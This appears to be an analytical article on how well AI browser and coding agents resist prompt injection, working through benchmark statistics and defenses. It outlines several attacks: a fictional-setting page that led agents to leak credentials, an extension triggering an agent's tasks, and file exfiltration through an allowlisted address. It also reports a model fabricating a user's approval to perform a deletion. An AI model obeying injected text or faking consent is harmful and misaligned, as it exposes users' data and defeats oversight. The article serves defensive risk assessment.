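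Opus 4.6 had an attack success rate of 0% on coding tasks and 78.6% on tasks that used a computer's screen. VentureBeat compared the two figures and described the change as moving the "same attack" from one setting to the other, but the tests used different scenarios, and the screen test used a stronger version of Gray Swan's automated attacker. The results show that a model can resist attacks well in one setting and badly in another, but they don't measure how much the setting alone matters.

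### What zero out of 129 shows

The true success rate can be above zero even when a test records no successes. Let p be the true chance that an attacker with ten attempts succeeds in a scenario like those in the July test. If the scenarios are independent, the chance of no successes in 129 of them is (1 − p)¹²⁹.

The 95% upper limit is the value of p that would produce such a lucky result only 5% of the time:

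(1 − p)¹²⁹ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 0.023

A true rate of up to about 2.3% is therefore compatible with the result. Dividing 3 by the number of trials is a quick approximation, and here it gives the same answer. If the true rate were 1%, a test of this size would still find no successes about 27% of the time. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 scenarios with no successes.

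The ten attempts in each scenario share the same page, task and safeguards. If the safeguards handle that page well, all ten will probably fail, so they provide much less evidence than ten separate scenarios would. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent would therefore make the limit too low, at about 0.23%.

The 2.3% limit also applies only to scenarios like the ones tested. Anthropic's staff chose those scenarios, so they aren't a random sample of the web, and a real attacker would look for whatever they left out. Baya and Untrusted Content Masking got their zeros on even fewer scenarios, so the case for them rests mainly on their design.

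### Why 200 attempts are not 200 separate chances

The February system card shows that an attacker who keeps trying is much more likely to succeed. In the test where Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, Anthropic reported that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in 78.6% of the scenarios.

If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the probability of at least one success in 200 would be:

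1 − (1 − 0.178)²⁰⁰ ≈ 1

If the attempts were independent, the chance of failing every time would be about one in 100 quadrillion, and the attacker would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts. The attempts must therefore be correlated, which means the result of one attempt in a scenario helps predict the results of the others.

A simple example shows how the published success rates can be 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% after 200. Later versions of the test have 14 scenarios, and 78.6% is 11 out of 14. Suppose that 3 scenarios are impossible to break and that each attempt in the other 11 succeeds 22.7% of the time. The average for a single attempt is then 11 × 22.7% ÷ 14, or about 17.8%. After 200 attempts, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in all 11 and failed in the other 3. The real scenarios probably vary more than this, and the attacker also learned between attempts.

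A company therefore can't work out its risk from the single-attempt rate. A persistent attacker will almost certainly get through if the agent's work resembles one of the 11 weak scenarios, but may gain nothing by persisting if it resembles one of the other three.

The safeguards available at the time nearly halved the success rate of a single attempt, from 17.8% to 9.7%, but closed only a few scenarios completely. Within 200 attempts, attackers still succeeded in 8 of 14 scenarios (57.1%).

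Anthropic points out that the attacker trained on these test cases, that the scenarios were simplified and that the agent could always find the hostile content, so real rates would probably be lower. In later cards, it also argues that real attackers usually don't know the target's set-up and risk detection when they repeat an attack. That argument is reasonable for a company's private invoice agent but less convincing for a consumer browser, because an attacker can install the same product, practise on it without alerting any victim and then, as Anthropic notes, send one email to a thousand inboxes.

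### The newest figures for Claude, GPT and Gemini

The Gray Swan benchmark is the closest thing to a comparison across the three companies. The table lists Opus 5 twice because it appears in both versions.

| Model | Version of the benchmark | Within 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
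| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | September 2026 | Not stated | 9.2% |

Opus 5's attack success rate more than doubled between July and September. The September version added new scenarios and attacks, and some requests went to an older model. The 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and the 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash therefore don't show which of those two is more robust. Claude's lead is clearer because it appears in both versions. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust non-Claude model in the September results, and most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%. These figures don't apply to later models from any of the three companies.

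OpenAI's own tests use a different scale. Tabbit's *OpenAI system card* lists GPT-5.6 Sol's scores as 1.000 for attacks through connectors and 0.910 for attacks through search and function calls. If these are the shares of attacks the model resisted, about 9% of the second group succeeded. OpenAI used its own set of attacks, so this figure can't go in the table above. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often than those directly in chat. The results for outside content matter more for a browser agent.

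A good score on this Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark doesn't guarantee a good result in a browser. Anthropic said at release that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on the benchmark, but attacks on the model without safeguards succeeded 29.7% of the time in the July browser test.

### The case that better models are enough

Fixed programs, labels and narrow permissions all take work to build, and many of them prevent the agent from completing legitimate tasks. If models with built-in safeguards almost never follow hostile instructions, a company could reasonably question whether to pay for these additional defenses.

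Vendors steadily improve their models by training them against attacks. Anthropic exposes Claude to hostile instructions in simulated web pages during training and rewards it for recognising and refusing them. It also keeps a library of attacks that succeed against a current model and uses it to train later models and probes. OpenAI trains new versions of its browser agent against the best attacks its automated attacker has found, and uses those attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards.

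Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet", and the browser figures support this among Opus models. Fable 5.1 did even better in one respect, with no successful attacks among the 2,826 requests it answered itself in a coding test against an especially strong attacker. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a classifier had already diverted about 64% of the requests, possibly including the most dangerous ones, to an older model. All the successful attacks came from those diverted requests.

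Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, takes a middle position, saying that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A commenter disputes the first point, arguing that the paper Schneier links to is about a different kind of attack and that future models might not mix instructions and data in one stream. Even if the commenter is right, companies have to secure the models they use now.

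### The case from stronger attackers

The coding tests also show how much a score depends on the attacker. In July, Anthropic reported that 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded across 40 scenarios. In September the figure was 2.68%, and more than half of the requests went to Opus 4.8. Gray Swan then trained its attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and 90.93% of attempts succeeded on the same 40 scenarios. With probes switched on, the rate fell to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

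Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test because the attacker was tested on the scenarios it had trained on. These were also coding tasks, so the result isn't an estimate for browsers. But the figure rose from 2.68% to 90.93% on the same scenarios, so it is hard to treat any low figure as a lasting property of a model.

The browser safeguards were also less effective against later attacks. In the test Anthropic published in November 2025, that month's safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. Against later attacks from professional red-teamers, the strongest safeguards from that month reduced the rate only from 17.6% to 16.7%, according to Anthropic. A company that relied on the 1.4% figure would have greatly overestimated its protection. OpenAI says that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully" solved.

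### Routes the scores don't cover

Attackers can use routes that a benchmark doesn't test. In June 2026, the security company LayerX showed that a hostile page could get agents to act as if they were in a fictional setting where their usual rules didn't apply. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reports that all six products tested, including Atlas, Comet and Claude's extension, then copied login credentials from an account the user was logged in to and sent them to the attacker. The credentials were harmless test data. LayerX says that OpenAI fixed the problem, Perplexity closed the report without acting, Anthropic's attempted fix failed, and the other three vendors didn't respond.

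This was a demonstration, so it gives no success rate, and it predates Opus 5. But it shows that several shipping products shared a weakness that remained after their vendors' testing. Limiting the agent to the sites its task needed would have kept it away from the account with the credentials.

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a July finding by Manifold Security that another browser extension could start some of Claude for Chrome's built-in tasks, because the product didn't check that the command came from the user. The agent could then read the user's email, documents and calendar. Even a model that resisted every hostile web page would be vulnerable, since the command seemed to come from its user.

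A model that resists attackers can still exceed its authority without being attacked. When Anthropic monitored its own use of Fable 5.1, it found the model getting around restrictions to finish a task in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. In one case, a check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written. Getting approval directly from the user, rather than through the agent, would have prevented this.

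Architectural limits can also fail if they allow too much. Researchers at PromptArmor found that hostile text in a file could make Claude Cowork, another of Anthropic's agents, send a user's confidential files to an attacker. Cowork's sandbox restricted data to a list of permitted addresses, but VentureBeat reports that the files left through an Anthropic address on that list.

### How much protection a task needs

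The two sides disagree more about how much risk is acceptable than about the evidence. A robust model reduces how often attacks succeed, and an enforced limit caps the harm when one does. For an agent that reads public pages and can't change or send anything, the model's robustness may be enough.

Omar's refund agent is different. Suppose it meets hostile content 10,000 times a year and one attack in 1,000 succeeds. No browser test has yet been large enough to demonstrate a rate that low. Ten attacks would succeed each year. If each task's token allows one refund of at most $58, they would cost the shop at most $580. If the agent uses Omar's own login instead, a single successful attack could refund every order he can access.
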